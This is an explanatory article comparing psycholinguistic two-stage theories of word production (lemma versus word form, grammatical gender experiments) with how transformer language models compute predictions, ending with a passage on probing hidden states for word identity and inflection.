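# Do transformer language models represent an abstract word before they choose its surface form?

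## The two stages of word production and the layers of a transformer

Most psycholinguistic theories of speech production split the retrieval of a single word into two steps. The speaker first selects an abstract word, which has a meaning and a grammar but no sound, and only then retrieves the sound. The abstract word is called a *lemma*. Kempen and Huijbers proposed the term in 1983, together with *lexeme* for the sound information that follows. In *Stages of Lexical Access*, Levelt and Schriefers adopted both terms but warned that two-stage access was an assumption that still needed evidence.

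Transformer language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and nearly every other current text generator, pass their input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and produce a piece of text only after the last one. The middle layers might hold an abstract word, including its grammar, which later layers then spell. They might instead hold only a meaning with no particular word attached, or only a shifting set of candidate spellings, with nothing abstract. Which of these is true is an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to misread without a fairly exact understanding of what the human theory proposes and what a transformer computes.

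### Naming a cloud in French

Suppose a French speaker sees a drawing of a cloud and names it *nuage*, or *un nuage* with the article. In *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999) described the steps between seeing the drawing and saying the word, and they implemented the core of the theory in a computer model called WEAVER++. People can easily start naming a clear picture within 600 milliseconds of its appearance, and in fluent speech they produce two or three words a second.

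The speaker first recognizes the object and must decide what to call it, since *sky* or *cumulus* might also fit, depending on the conversation. The result is an active concept, CLOUD. WEAVER++ represents each concept as a single node in a network, and activation spreads from CLOUD to related nodes such as FOG and MIST.

Each active concept passes activation on to its lemma. So the lemma of *nuage* becomes active, but so do those of *brouillard* (fog) and *brume* (mist), and the speaker needs exactly one. WEAVER++ settles this with a ratio. In any short interval, the probability of selecting a lemma is its share of the total activation:

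$$p(\textit{nuage}) = \frac{a_{\textit{nuage}}}{\sum_k a_k}$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of lemma $k$. With made-up activations of 6 for *nuage* and 2 for each of the other two, the probability is 0.6 per interval. If a voice says "brouillard" just as the picture appears and lifts that lemma to 6 as well, the probability drops to 6/14, or about 0.43, and selection takes longer on average. No lemma suppresses another. As Verdonschot explains in *Meaning to Form*, the rivals only affect how long the winner takes. The program also checks that the lemma really is the name of the intended concept, and this check supplies part of its own name (Word Encoding by Activation and VERification).

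Selecting the lemma makes the word's grammatical properties available. *Nuage* ("cloud"), for example, is a countable masculine noun. The speaker needs the gender to choose an article, which for *nuage* is *un* rather than *une*. *Semantically Transparent and Opaque Compounds in German Noun-Phrase Production* illustrates the process with *das Haus* ("the house"). A picture activates a concept, which activates several lemmas. The speaker selects one of them along with its neuter gender, and the selected lemma then activates the forms *das* and *Haus*.

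The speaker retrieves no sound until this point. The speaker then retrieves the word's morphemes (its smallest meaningful parts), its pattern of syllables and stress, and its individual speech sounds. *Nuage* has one morpheme, usually one syllable, and the sounds /n/, /ɥ/, /a/ and /ʒ/. Next, the speaker fits the sounds into syllables. This has to be done each time the word is spoken, because the syllable boundaries depend on the neighbouring words. In *un nuage épais* ("a thick cloud"), the final consonant of *nuage* begins the next syllable, roughly *nua-gé-pais*. Verdonschot's English example is *hike is*, which is pronounced *hi-kis*. Finally, the speaker turns the syllables into a plan for moving the tongue, lips and other articulators, and carries it out.

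Levelt and colleagues describe the process as "staged and feedforward", and WEAVER++ implements this strictly. A lemma that loses the competition sends no activation to the form level, so if *brouillard* loses, its lemma never activates its sounds. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim contrast this in *Word Production* with Dell's interactive model, which keeps the two steps but lets activation run in both directions between meanings, words and sounds during each step. The sounds of *nuage* therefore become partly active before the speaker has settled on the word, and they can influence which word wins.

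Meyer, who developed the theory with two colleagues, has since reviewed the experiments on its grammatical side. In *The elusive lemma*, Meyer (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether speakers access abstract grammatical information when they produce a single word. The theory still provides an unusually clear hypothesis to test on a language model, but it is not settled enough as an account of people to be a standard for judging one.

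### One prediction in a transformer

A text model can be given a similar job. If the input is *Ce qui flotte dans le ciel et apporte la pluie, c'est un* ("What floats in the sky and brings rain is a"), the next word should be *nuage*. Here we assume the model is decoder-only, a common design in which each position can draw on the text before it but not after it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) covers this design at length.

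A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. Depending on the vocabulary, *nuage* could be a single token or two, such as *nu* and *age*. The model then looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer in turn revises the vector at every position in the text, and the vector it produces is the hidden state at that layer. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

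Every layer makes two additions to the vector. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^{(0)}$ as the embedding. In the form that *From Directions to Cones* (2025) gives, slightly relabelled, the update is

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

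The first line is attention, which brings in information from position $i$ and all earlier positions. This is how *ciel* and *pluie* influence the word after *un*. The second line is a feed-forward network (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The formulas leave out a rescaling step that models normally apply before each block.

So layers add to the vector and never replace it, though an addition can cancel an earlier one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the state after any layer as the initial state plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far. In Gaperon, there are 64 such additions per position. The same paper treats this running sum, called the residual stream, as the only channel that carries information between blocks. If a transformer represents a lemma and later layers use it, the lemma must therefore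 be somewhere in the hidden states.

After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Multiplying each of these vectors with the final hidden state gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t_{i+1}=v \mid t_1,\dots,t_i) = \frac{\exp\big(w_v \cdot h_i^{(L)}\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big(w_u \cdot h_i^{(L)}\big)}$$

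Here $L$ is the number of layers and $u$ runs over the vocabulary. The prediction comes from the last position, which is the only one with access to the entire input. In the example, that position belongs to the token *un*. Its vector starts as the embedding of an article, and after $2L$ additions it has to make a noun likely. The system then samples a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

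The softmax and the selection rule in WEAVER++ both divide the strength of one candidate by the total strength of all candidates. In WEAVER++ the candidates are lemmas, and the sounds come later, whereas in a transformer the candidates are tokens, which are already pieces of spelling. The transformer's design doesn't force it to pick one abstract word at an earlier point and drop the rest, so a hidden state could in principle favor both *nuage* and *brouillard* up to the final layer.

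Engineers can build such a point into a model. The production model in *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) has a winner-take-all competition that selects one lemma, followed by a threshold between that lemma and its sound form. A transformer has no such built-in mechanism, so anything lemma-like inside it would have to come from training, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be as clearly separated as the stages in a diagram.

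*Before the Word* (2026), which examines how small language models fail to name things from a description, holds that a language model has no separate lexeme stage like the one in theories of human word production. It limits the analogy with people to a pattern of outcomes in which a model fails to produce a name but succeeds in a related selection task. The claim about the lexeme stage seems right as a description of the architecture. Experiments on the hidden states are still needed to test whether training has produced some division of labour between earlier and later layers.

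Whatever experiments find, a text model's second stage could at most be the choice of a written form, because the model produces tokens rather than sounds. In French, *nuage* and *nuages* sound the same on their own, so a speaker needs only one pronunciation, while a text model has to choose between two spellings. *Vert* (green), *verre* (glass) and *vers* (toward) also sound the same but are spelled differently. The later steps of the theory of human word production, in which the speaker builds syllables and plans mouth movements, have no counterpart in a text model.

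### Four terms that are easy to mix up

Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists use the word *lemma* for different things, which causes much of the confusion in this area. We need to distinguish four terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A meaning not yet tied to any word or language | CLOUD, which French, German and English speakers can all have in mind |
| Lemma | An abstract word that a speaker selects for production; it gives access to grammar but not to sound | The masculine, countable French noun for CLOUD |
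| Dictionary lemma | The citation form that inflected forms share | *nuage* as the headword for *nuage* and *nuages* |
| Word form | The sound or spelling of a word | The letters *n-u-a-g-e-s* |

The difference between a concept and a lemma is clearest when one language has two words for the same thing. French has two words for a bicycle, *vélo*, which is masculine, and *bicyclette*, which is feminine, so the difference in gender can't come from the concept. Gender also varies between languages, as with the word for "cloud", which is masculine in French (*le nuage*) but feminine in German (*die Wolke*).

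The distinction between lemmas and word forms also shows in the opposite case, where two words share one form. In French, *voile* is masculine when it means a veil and feminine when it means a sail. The two words are spelled and pronounced the same, so a speaker can't choose the right article from the form alone and has to know which word is meant.

The dictionary lemma causes the most trouble in practice. Computational linguists routinely group *walk*, *walks* and *walked* under the entry *walk*, and they usually mean this entry when they train a probe (a small classifier that reads some property off a hidden state) to recover "the lemma". But a dictionary lemma is itself a written form, chosen by lexicographers to stand for the others, so a probe might get from *walked* to *walk* just by recognizing the first four letters. Success on pairs like *went* and *go* is harder to explain that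 way, but it would still show only that the model connects the forms of one word. The two-stage theory makes a stronger claim, that the lemma helps produce a word the speaker has not yet said. Many probing experiments look at a word that is already in the model's input.

### What would count as a lemma in a model

To count as lemma-like, a state inside a language model should pass four tests: abstractness, word-specific grammar, order and use. The tests can apply to part of a hidden state, such as a particular direction in the vector space, as long as that part stays the same across sentences and behaves as a lemma should. The full hidden state also carries a great deal of information about the preceding text, so the vector before *nuage* will differ from sentence to sentence.

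If a model represents an abstract word, the word's different forms should share that representation. For the French noun *nuage*, the same state should be present when the model is about to write the singular *nuage* and when it is about to write the plural *nuages*. Capitalization provides a weaker test, since vocabularies often have separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter, such as *Nuage* at the start of a sentence. These tests rule out a state tied to a single spelling, but they don't rule out a concept, because CLOUD is shared by *nuage*, *Wolke* and *cloud* as well as by the forms of each word. Much of the evidence that seems to support lemmas therefore shows that a model represents something more abstract than a spelling, but not whether it represents a word.

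This is why the state also has to carry word-specific grammar, the grammatical properties that the concept does not determine. Gender is the best example, as *vélo* and *bicyclette* illustrate. Countability can be another, since English *advice* has no ordinary plural, while French *conseil*, with much the same meaning, does. But spelling often predicts gender. Most French nouns that end in *-age* are masculine, so a state that contained only a noun's last few letters would give the right gender for *nuage* but the wrong one for *image*, *page* and *plage*, which are feminine. An experiment designed to find word-specific grammar needs exceptions like these, or it may find only spelling. It also needs to control for meaning, since French nouns for men and women mostly have the expected gender.

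The test of order is whether a word's grammar and identity are available at earlier layers than its form. In WEAVER++ the order is strict, because no sound becomes active until the speaker has selected a lemma. A transformer might show a less strict order, with gender readable from the middle layers and the exact token only near the top. (Whether depth in a network can stand for time in a speaker is a separate question.) French gender has two values, so a probe that guesses will be right about half the time, whereas the model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Gender may well seem to become available first because it is easier to predict, even if both kinds of information build up together. A better design would make the form equally easy to predict, for example by having the probe choose between two given nouns, and would test gender and form on the same word in the same position.

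The hardest test, and probably the most informative, is whether the model uses the suspected lemma. A probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's output, so the researcher has to change the state and see whether the word changes, along with the words that agree with it. For example, suppose a model has just processed *c'est* and is about to write *un vélo*. The researcher replaces the suspected lemma with the corresponding state from a run in which the model was about to write *bicyclette*. If the replaced state was a lemma, the model should write *une bicyclette*. Output like *un bicyclette* would suggest that the intervention had transferred the spelling without the gender, and *une vélo* that it had transferred only the gender.

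Even if the model writes *une bicyclette*, the intervention may have changed only the article, since *vélo* no longer fits after *une*. Starting from *deux* ("two") avoids this problem because *deux* has no gender, so either *vélos* or *bicyclettes* can follow it. If the model writes *une bicyclette verte*, the feminine ending on *verte* may not come from the altered state either, because the article and the noun are already in the input by then.

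## Human evidence for the lemma, and the dispute over grammatical gender

Psychologists cannot copy a mental state from one speaker into another, so they look for the lemma indirectly. The oldest evidence comes from slips of the tongue. When speakers swap two words, as in "I left the briefcase in my cigar", the words usually belong to the same grammatical class, here nouns. Swapped sounds, as in "lorck yibrary" for "York library", tend to be similar to each other and often come from words of different classes. Speakers therefore seem to put words into their grammatical places at one stage and fill in the sounds at another.

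Both sides of the dispute accept the slips as good evidence for two stages, but *How Many Levels of Processing Are There in Lexical Access?* (Caramazza, 1997) argues that neither stage needs a lemma. The slips only require that speakers choose a word with its grammar first and retrieve its sounds afterwards. The word they choose could already be specific to speech or to writing, rather than an abstract word that serves for both.

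Much of the argument since then has been about grammatical gender, because a noun's meaning usually doesn't determine its gender. A speaker who knows a noun's gender must have retrieved information about that particular word. Most of the experiments used Italian or Dutch.

### Knowing the gender of a word that won't come

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a speaker is sure they know a word and feels that it is about to come, but can't say it. According to the two-stage theory, the speaker has selected the lemma but failed to retrieve the word's sound. If so, the speaker should know the word's gender even without any idea of how it sounds.

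Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997), in *Grammatical Gender Is on the Tip of Italian Tongues*, tested this on 60 students at the University of Trieste. The researchers wrote dictionary-style definitions for 54 Italian nouns, half masculine and half feminine, all naming objects or abstract things. Students who couldn't supply the word for a definition rated how well they felt they knew it. They then guessed its gender, its number of syllables and as many of its letters as possible, and listed any other words that came to mind. The researchers then revealed the word and asked whether it was the one the student had been looking for. They counted a yes as a positive tip-of-the-tongue state and a no as a negative one. The negative states serve as a control, because a student looking for a different word could only guess the gender of the revealed one.

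The 3,240 trials produced 297 positive and 612 negative states. Students gave the right gender in 84% of the positive states and 53% of the negative ones. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Most Italian nouns in *-o* are masculine and most in *-a* are feminine, so a student who half remembered the ending could have worked out the gender from it. Other endings, such as the *-e* of *sperone* ("spur", masculine) and the *-i* of *prognosi* ("prognosis", feminine), occur in nouns of both genders and so don't reveal it. For the 17 nouns on the list with irregular endings, students in positive states were still right in 61 of 76 cases (80%), against 112 of 229 (49%) in negative states. The researchers also looked only at cases in which students had reported nothing correct about the letters or syllables, and the figures were 80% and 52%. Only 27 positive cases meet both restrictions,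 too few to be strong evidence alone, but students were right in 22 of them (81%).

Vigliocco and colleagues infer that the students got the gender from a representation between concept and sound, which belongs to a particular word and includes its grammar but not its pronunciation. The gender cannot have come from the concept, because Italian has synonyms that differ in gender, such as *sasso* (masculine) and *pietra* (feminine) for "stone". It doesn't seem to have come from the sound either, because students knew the gender even when they could report none of the sound.

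The step about meaning seems solid, but the step about sound is weaker, because people who can't report a single letter may still have some of the word's form active in memory. The scoring may also have slightly raised accuracy on the gender question. Vigliocco and colleagues counted a state as positive if the student found the word while filling in the response sheet, and some of those students may have had the word in mind by the time they answered that question.

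### Whether the sound depends on the gender

Caramazza and Miozzo (1997), in *The relation between syntactic and phonological knowledge in lexical access*, accept the finding but reject the conclusion. If people can know a word's gender without its sound, memory must store the two separately, but this doesn't show how many word-sized units lie between the meaning and the individual sounds. A single unit per word could explain the finding if it had one link to the word's gender and another to its sounds. If only the link to the sounds failed, the speaker would know the gender but be unable to say the word, like the students in Trieste.

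The two designs differ on whether the opposite failure is possible, where a speaker knows a word's first sound but not its gender. If speakers have to go through a lemma and its grammar to reach the sound, this should never happen. If a single unit has separate links to gender and sound, either link can fail while the other works. So Caramazza and Miozzo asked whether people who got the first sound right were also more likely to get the gender right.

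Caramazza and Miozzo used 152 uncommon Italian nouns, such as *biga* ("chariot") and *geroglifico* ("hieroglyphic"), and presented each with a picture, a definition or both. Participants at the University of Padua had 15 seconds to name each one. In the first experiment, 53 speakers answered questions about each missing word's gender, final sound, number of syllables and first sound. In the second, 42 speakers answered questions only about gender and first sound, in case the longer list had interfered with memory. As a baseline, the researchers used words that the participants didn't know or weren't looking for.

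Gender has only two values, so people often guess it correctly, while they rarely guess a first sound. To compare the two, we can apply a standard correction. If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $g$ the share that people get right by guessing, the share they actually know is

$$k = \frac{c-g}{1-g}$$

assuming that people either know the answer or guess at the baseline rate. The last column of the table applies this to the results of Caramazza and Miozzo.

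| Experiment and question | Correct in tip-of-the-tongue states | Correct in the baseline | Known, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, gender | 73.8% | 51.3% | 46% |
| First, first sound | 28.3% | 9.9% | 20% |
| Second, gender | 67.8% | 50.1% | 35% |
| Second, first sound | 57.5% | 9.0% | 53% |

The correlation between getting the gender right and getting the first sound right, averaged over participants, was close to zero in both experiments (−0.085 in the first and 0.034 in the second).

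Two rough calculations suggest that these results count against the theory. If people could know the first sound only when they knew the gender, the figures from the first experiment would imply a correlation of about 0.24, which is above the 95% interval that Caramazza and Miozzo give for the average correlation (−0.33 to 0.13). In the second experiment, people knew the gender of 35% of the words, so under the same assumption they could have known the first sound of at most 35%. Lucky guesses would have raised their score to about 41%, but they scored 57.5%.

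In an earlier experiment, the same two researchers had people choose between two options for each feature, which made gender and sound equally easy to guess. People in tip-of-the-tongue states chose the right gender no more often than the right first letter (70.6% versus 71.8% of the time).

Caramazza and Miozzo also looked again at the Trieste data for the students who had given the wrong gender. In positive states, 60% of these students reported some of the word's sound correctly, against 34% in negative states. If they had failed to reach the right lemma, the first figure should have been no higher than the second.

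Together, the results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which speakers must retrieve a word's gender before they can retrieve its sound. They are evidence against the lemma itself only if selecting a lemma always involves retrieving its gender.

### Caramazza's model without a lemma level

Caramazza's alternative, the independent network model, keeps meaning, grammar and word form in separate networks. In this model, a French speaker who wants to name a cloud activates a set of meaning features, perhaps "in the sky", "made of water" and "white", rather than a single node for CLOUD. These features send activation to the grammar and word-form networks at the same time.

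In the network of word forms, *nuage* receives the most activation because it matches all of the features, while *brouillard* ("fog") matches only some of them. In the grammar network, the features partly activate "noun" but don't activate masculine more than feminine. Masculine reaches its threshold only after the speaker has selected the form node for *nuage* and that node has added its own activation. The node also activates the individual sounds.

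Caramazza expects that gender normally becomes available before the individual sounds. But in his model the sounds don't depend on gender, so a speaker in a tip-of-the-tongue state or with brain damage may retrieve some of the sounds and not the gender. This is how he explains the missing correlation.

Caramazza proposes that each word has two form nodes, one for speaking and one for writing. His main evidence comes from people with brain damage, including a patient who called tweezers "pliers" and then wrote "needle". If speech and writing both started from the same abstract word, it would be odd for them to produce different errors.

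This part of the dispute matters less for a text model, because it produces only writing and there is no speech to compare. Its hidden states would look much the same whether they represented an abstract word for both speech and writing or a whole-word unit for writing alone. Caramazza allows that his written node could be called an "orthographic lemma". The node stands for a stem, so *nuage* and *nuages* would share it, and it gives access to the word's gender before its individual letters. A state like this in a transformer could pass all four tests from the previous section, and it would fit both Caramazza's model and the theory he opposes.

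### Gender that is active but not selected

In *A case for the lemma/lexeme distinction in models of speaking*, Roelofs, Meyer and Levelt (1998) answered that their theory doesn't predict a correlation. Speakers must select a lemma before they can retrieve its sound, but selecting the lemma only activates its gender. They select the gender in a further step, and only if the phrase needs it. A Dutch speaker has to know the gender of *tafel* ("table") to choose between the articles *de* and *het*, but can say *tafel* alone without it. In this theory, selecting the gender and retrieving the sound are separate steps that follow lemma selection, and either can fail without the other.

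Experiments with pictures and distracting words support this distinction. Schriefers asked Dutch speakers to describe pictures of coloured objects with phrases such as *de groene tafel* ("the green table") while ignoring a word printed over each picture. They answered faster when that word had the same gender as the noun in their phrase. Jescheniak found no such effect when speakers produced only the noun, as expected if they didn't select its gender.

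The reply works, but if gender and sound branch off separately, tip-of-the-tongue data can't distinguish a lemma from Caramazza's single node. The results from Trieste then support some intermediate unit, but not the lemma in particular. Caramazza had already considered a lemma that can be retrieved without its grammar, and he thought it would be a "contentless waystation" that explained nothing.

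So Roelofs and colleagues needed other evidence for a separate lemma, and one of their arguments concerns homophones. Some English speakers pronounce *more* and *moor* alike, though *moor* is much rarer. People generally produce rare words more slowly than common ones, but Jescheniak and Levelt found that people produced rare homophones as quickly as common words. This makes sense if the two words have separate lemmas but share a form, because every use of *more* is also practice with the form of *moor*. It is harder to explain if each word has its own form node. However, later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether rare homophones have this advantage.

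Roelofs and colleagues also doubted that tip-of-the-tongue states could show the normal order of retrieval. People in these states have time to reflect on a word, whereas naming a picture takes well under a second. They wanted evidence from people as they prepared to speak, and a group in Nijmegen had already produced some.

### Gender 40 milliseconds before the first sound

Van Turennout, Hagoort and Brown (1999), in *The Time Course of Grammatical and Phonological Processing During Speaking*, timed the retrieval of gender and sound by recording how people prepared to move their hands. Before a hand movement, electrical activity is strongest over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. Electrodes on the scalp can therefore show which hand a person is getting ready to use, even if the hand never moves. The measure is called the lateralized readiness potential:

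$$\mathrm{LRP} = (V_{\text{left}}-V_{\text{right}})_{\text{right-hand trials}} - (V_{\text{left}}-V_{\text{right}})_{\text{left-hand trials}}$$

Here $V_{\text{left}}$ and $V_{\text{right}}$ are the voltages over the left and right motor cortex. The subtraction removes any difference between the two sides of the head that is unrelated to the choice of hand.

Sixteen Dutch speakers saw drawings in red or yellow and named them with phrases such as *rood bed* ("red bed") or *rode tafel* ("red table"). The adjective's ending depends on the noun's gender, so the speakers needed the gender to form the phrase. On half the trials, a frame appeared around the picture after 150 milliseconds. When they saw it, they had to make a decision about the noun, and sometimes press a button, before naming the picture.

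In one version, the noun's gender determined which hand to use, left for nouns that take *de* and right for nouns that take *het*, but participants pressed only if the noun began with /b/ and not if it began with /s/. The Dutch word for a shoe is *schoen*, which takes *de* and begins with /s/, so a participant who saw a picture of a shoe should not press anything. But if the gender becomes available before the first sound, the participant will start to prepare the left hand and then stop. If the first sound becomes available earlier, there is no reason to prepare either hand.

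On trials where participants correctly held back, hand preparation became detectable 370 milliseconds after the picture appeared. At first it developed as it did on trials where they pressed the button. The two curves began to separate at 410 milliseconds, and by 620 milliseconds the preparation on the no-press trials had faded away. Van Turennout and colleagues concluded that gender was affecting the hand by 370 milliseconds and the first sound by 410. This 40-millisecond difference appears in the subtitle of a shorter report by the same three researchers, *Brain activity during speaking* (1998).

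That result could also have arisen if both kinds of information were available at the same time and participants used whichever one told them which hand to prepare. To test this, van Turennout and colleagues swapped the two roles in a second experiment, so that the first sound determined the hand and the gender determined whether to press. If people always chose a hand first, they should again have shown some preparation on no-press trials, but they showed none. Eight people took part in both experiments, and they showed preparation on no-press trials only in the first.

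The swap is good evidence that gender came first in this task, but the estimate of a 40-millisecond gap is much less secure. The analysis tested 50-millisecond windows in steps of 10, so the gap is small compared with what the method can resolve. In the first experiment, preparation on no-press trials began at 360 milliseconds for the eight people who did both experiments and at 410 for the other eight, a bigger difference than the effect itself. In the second experiment, preparation based on the first sound began at 380 milliseconds, only 10 milliseconds later than preparation based on gender in the first, although the two times aren't strictly comparable because people were faster overall in the second experiment. The choice of pictures may also have favoured gender. The researchers kept only pictures whose gender people could judge correctly in under about 850 milliseconds, but set no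 such condition for the first sound.

Even if speakers retrieve gender before sound, that doesn't settle the dispute with Caramazza, because in his model gender also becomes available before the individual sounds in normal speech. Roelofs and colleagues are correct that his model doesn't require this order. But the Nijmegen participants were producing adjectives that had to agree with the noun, so the experiments don't show whether speakers retrieve gender before sound, or at all, when they say a noun alone.

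Later work has also cast doubt on the order. *Talking out of order* reports another experiment of the same type, on how the order of the two tasks affects the timing, and found no clear evidence that people retrieve gender before sound. Which came first depended on task order, and the paper suggests this may have distorted earlier estimates too. It favours the view that speakers retrieve both in parallel, with attention affecting which is ready first.

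*The cortical dynamics of speaking* reports magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, from people speaking aloud. The analysis compared brain activity for common and rare words, treating a difference as a sign of access to the word itself. It also compared words that begin with a lip sound, like *monkey*, with words that begin with a sound made by the front of the tongue, like *donkey*. If speakers found the word well before its sounds, the difference between common and rare words should have appeared first. Instead, both differences appeared together within 200 milliseconds, in parts of the temporal and frontal cortex that included the motor cortex.

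This is a problem for theories with long delays between stages, but it doesn't test the lemma directly. The recordings compared words by how common they were and how they began, not by gender. Roelofs and colleagues also attribute the advantage of common words to the form stage, so on their account both effects concern the form, and it's unsurprising that they coincide. They would still have to explain how speakers reach the form so early. The figure of 200 milliseconds doesn't directly contradict those of 370 and 410 either, because hand preparation depends on when people use information as well as when they retrieve it.

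In Dell's interactive model, sounds become partly active while the speaker is still choosing a word. This model fits the early sound effects better than WEAVER++ does, and it also has two steps. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence against a strict sequence than against an abstract word.

### Whether gender comes from the word form

Introductory accounts of the lemma sometimes mention evidence that speakers retrieve a noun's gender from its form rather than from its lemma. The claim goes back to *Phonological facilitation of grammatical gender retrieval* (Starreveld and La Heij, 2004), which tested Caramazza's model on Dutch speakers.

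They ran three experiments in which people responded to a picture while ignoring a distracting word. Depending on the experiment, people said the noun, the article with the noun, or the article alone, or decided the noun's gender. The researchers measured whether a distractor that sounded like the noun, such as *tabak* ("tobacco") for a picture of a table (*tafel*), affected the responses.

A similar-sounding word predictably helps people say *tafel*, but a person who only has to say the article *de* doesn't need to pronounce the noun. If gender comes from the lemma, which has no sound, a similar-sounding word should have little or no effect on producing the article. Starreveld and La Heij found clear effects of sound in the tasks that required gender. They argued that these effects follow naturally from Caramazza's model, in which the speaker reaches the gender through the word-form node,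 and that theories with a lemma have trouble explaining the effects or their size.

The "form" here is a node for the whole word, with a link to its gender. A speaker could use that link without knowing any of the individual sounds, so this does not show that people work out the gender from how a noun sounds. Both the Trieste and Padua studies also found that irregular endings made little difference to how well people knew the gender.

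The results can also be explained without giving up the lemma. In *The naming of gender-marked pronouns supports interactivity in models of lexical access*, Navarrete and Costa had Spanish speakers name pictures in sentences that contained either the noun or a pronoun. To use the pronoun, a speaker has to find the noun to get its gender, but never says the noun. Distractors that sounded like the noun helped with both pronouns and nouns, and the effect also appeared in a second experiment in Italian.

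Navarrete and Costa take this as evidence that activation flows back from sounds to words. A distractor like *tabak* would activate the sounds it shares with *tafel*, and these would pass some activation back to the word *tafel*. The speaker would then select the word, and so have its gender, sooner, even though the gender belongs to the abstract word and not to its form.

The effect is therefore hard to explain if activation flows only forward, from lemma to sound. It doesn't show where speakers store gender, since both Caramazza's model and an interactive model with lemmas can account for it. The effect is real, but the evidence is not strong enough to state as fact that gender comes from the word form.

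### The lemma in 2026

Meyer, who helped write the 1998 reply, now regards the question as open. She still considers the lemma well motivated as theory and as part of WEAVER++, but she doubts that more experiments of the established kinds will settle whether speakers use it. She suggests studying longer utterances, in which speakers have to use the grammar of their words.

Gender seems best studied in phrases that require agreement. Dutch speakers showed an effect of gender when they had to say *de groene tafel* but not when they said only *tafel*, and the evidence from Nijmegen also came from phrases with agreement. The same approach makes sense for language models, because a model that is about to write a French noun with its article and adjective needs the noun's gender. If gender were missing when a model was about to write a bare noun, that wouldn't show that the model differs from people,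 since nobody knows whether people retrieve gender then.

Krauska and Lau (2023), in *Moving Away From Lexicalism in Psycho- and Neuro-Linguistics*, go further than Caramazza and drop the idea that speakers retrieve words as ready-made units. Their argument comes mainly from linguistics. Across a wide range of languages, the rules that build sentences also operate inside words, and both the meaning and the form of a word can depend on the structure around it. They propose that speakers store two separate sets of links, one between meaning and grammatical structure and the other between grammatical structure and form. In their model, a single process retrieves and assembles the structure.

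In such a model, the links need not correspond to single words. The idiom *kick the bucket* has one meaning spread over several pieces of grammar, and French *au* is one form for both the preposition *à* and the article *le*. The model has no lemma, because no single unit holds each word's meaning and grammar, but it still separates grammar from form. A transformer could work similarly. It might pass the tests of order and use for gender without having a single state that represents *nuage* as an abstract word, so an experiment that looked only for such a state could miss a real separation between grammar and spelling.

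## Probing: which layers carry word identity, meaning and grammar

Researchers can record every hidden state of a language model, but the states are hard to interpret, so researchers usually train a probe to predict a property of a word, such as whether it is plural, from the hidden state at that word. If the probe predicts this accurately, the state must contain some information about grammatical number.

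Probing has produced a fairly detailed account of how models process the words in their input, but much less information about the words they are about to generate.

### How to train and check a probe

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 transformer models in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, though not every model in every language. They ran whole sentences through each model and saved the hidden state at each target word after every layer. If a word had several tokens, they used the last token's state. For the English word *walked*, one probe had to predict the dictionary form, *walk*, and another the inflection, past tense.

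Each layer gets its own probes. The simpler of the two kinds that Li and Subramani used is a table of weights $W$, which a single formula calculates from the training data:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the hidden state at one training word. $Y$ has a column for every possible answer, and each row has a 1 in the column for the right answer and 0 in the others. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, and $I$ is the identity matrix. To label a new word with hidden state $h$, the probe computes $hW$ and picks the answer whose column has the highest value. The language model doesn't change.

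A probe can predict a property accurately even if the model doesn't represent that property. For example, if *nuage* appears fifty times in the training sentences and the probe can recognize the word, it can memorize the answer "masculine" for it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises a similar problem with probes for grammatical category.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A word keeps its random label in every sentence, so the probe can learn the labels only by recognizing words and memorizing what goes with each. Subtracting this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task gives the probe's selectivity at layer $\ell$:

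$$\mathrm{Sel}_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}_\ell^{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_\ell^{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model older than the transformers discussed here, with 45 parts of speech as the real labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high score on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labels.

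Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognize individual words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone. The probe has to recognize each word to learn its label, and some layers make that easier than others. A high score on this control task can therefore mean that the probe is good at memorizing or that the layer represents the word's identity clearly.

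### Word identity fades, inflection stays

Li and Subramani found that probes identified a word's dictionary lemma most accurately near the input. In the English tests, accuracy fell from 98% to 77% between the start and end of Pythia 6.9B, and from 86% to 51% in BERT Base. The steepest drop was in Turkish, from about 95% to 25% on average. Inflection remained readable throughout. In English, linear probes identified it with about 90% accuracy or more at every depth of every model.

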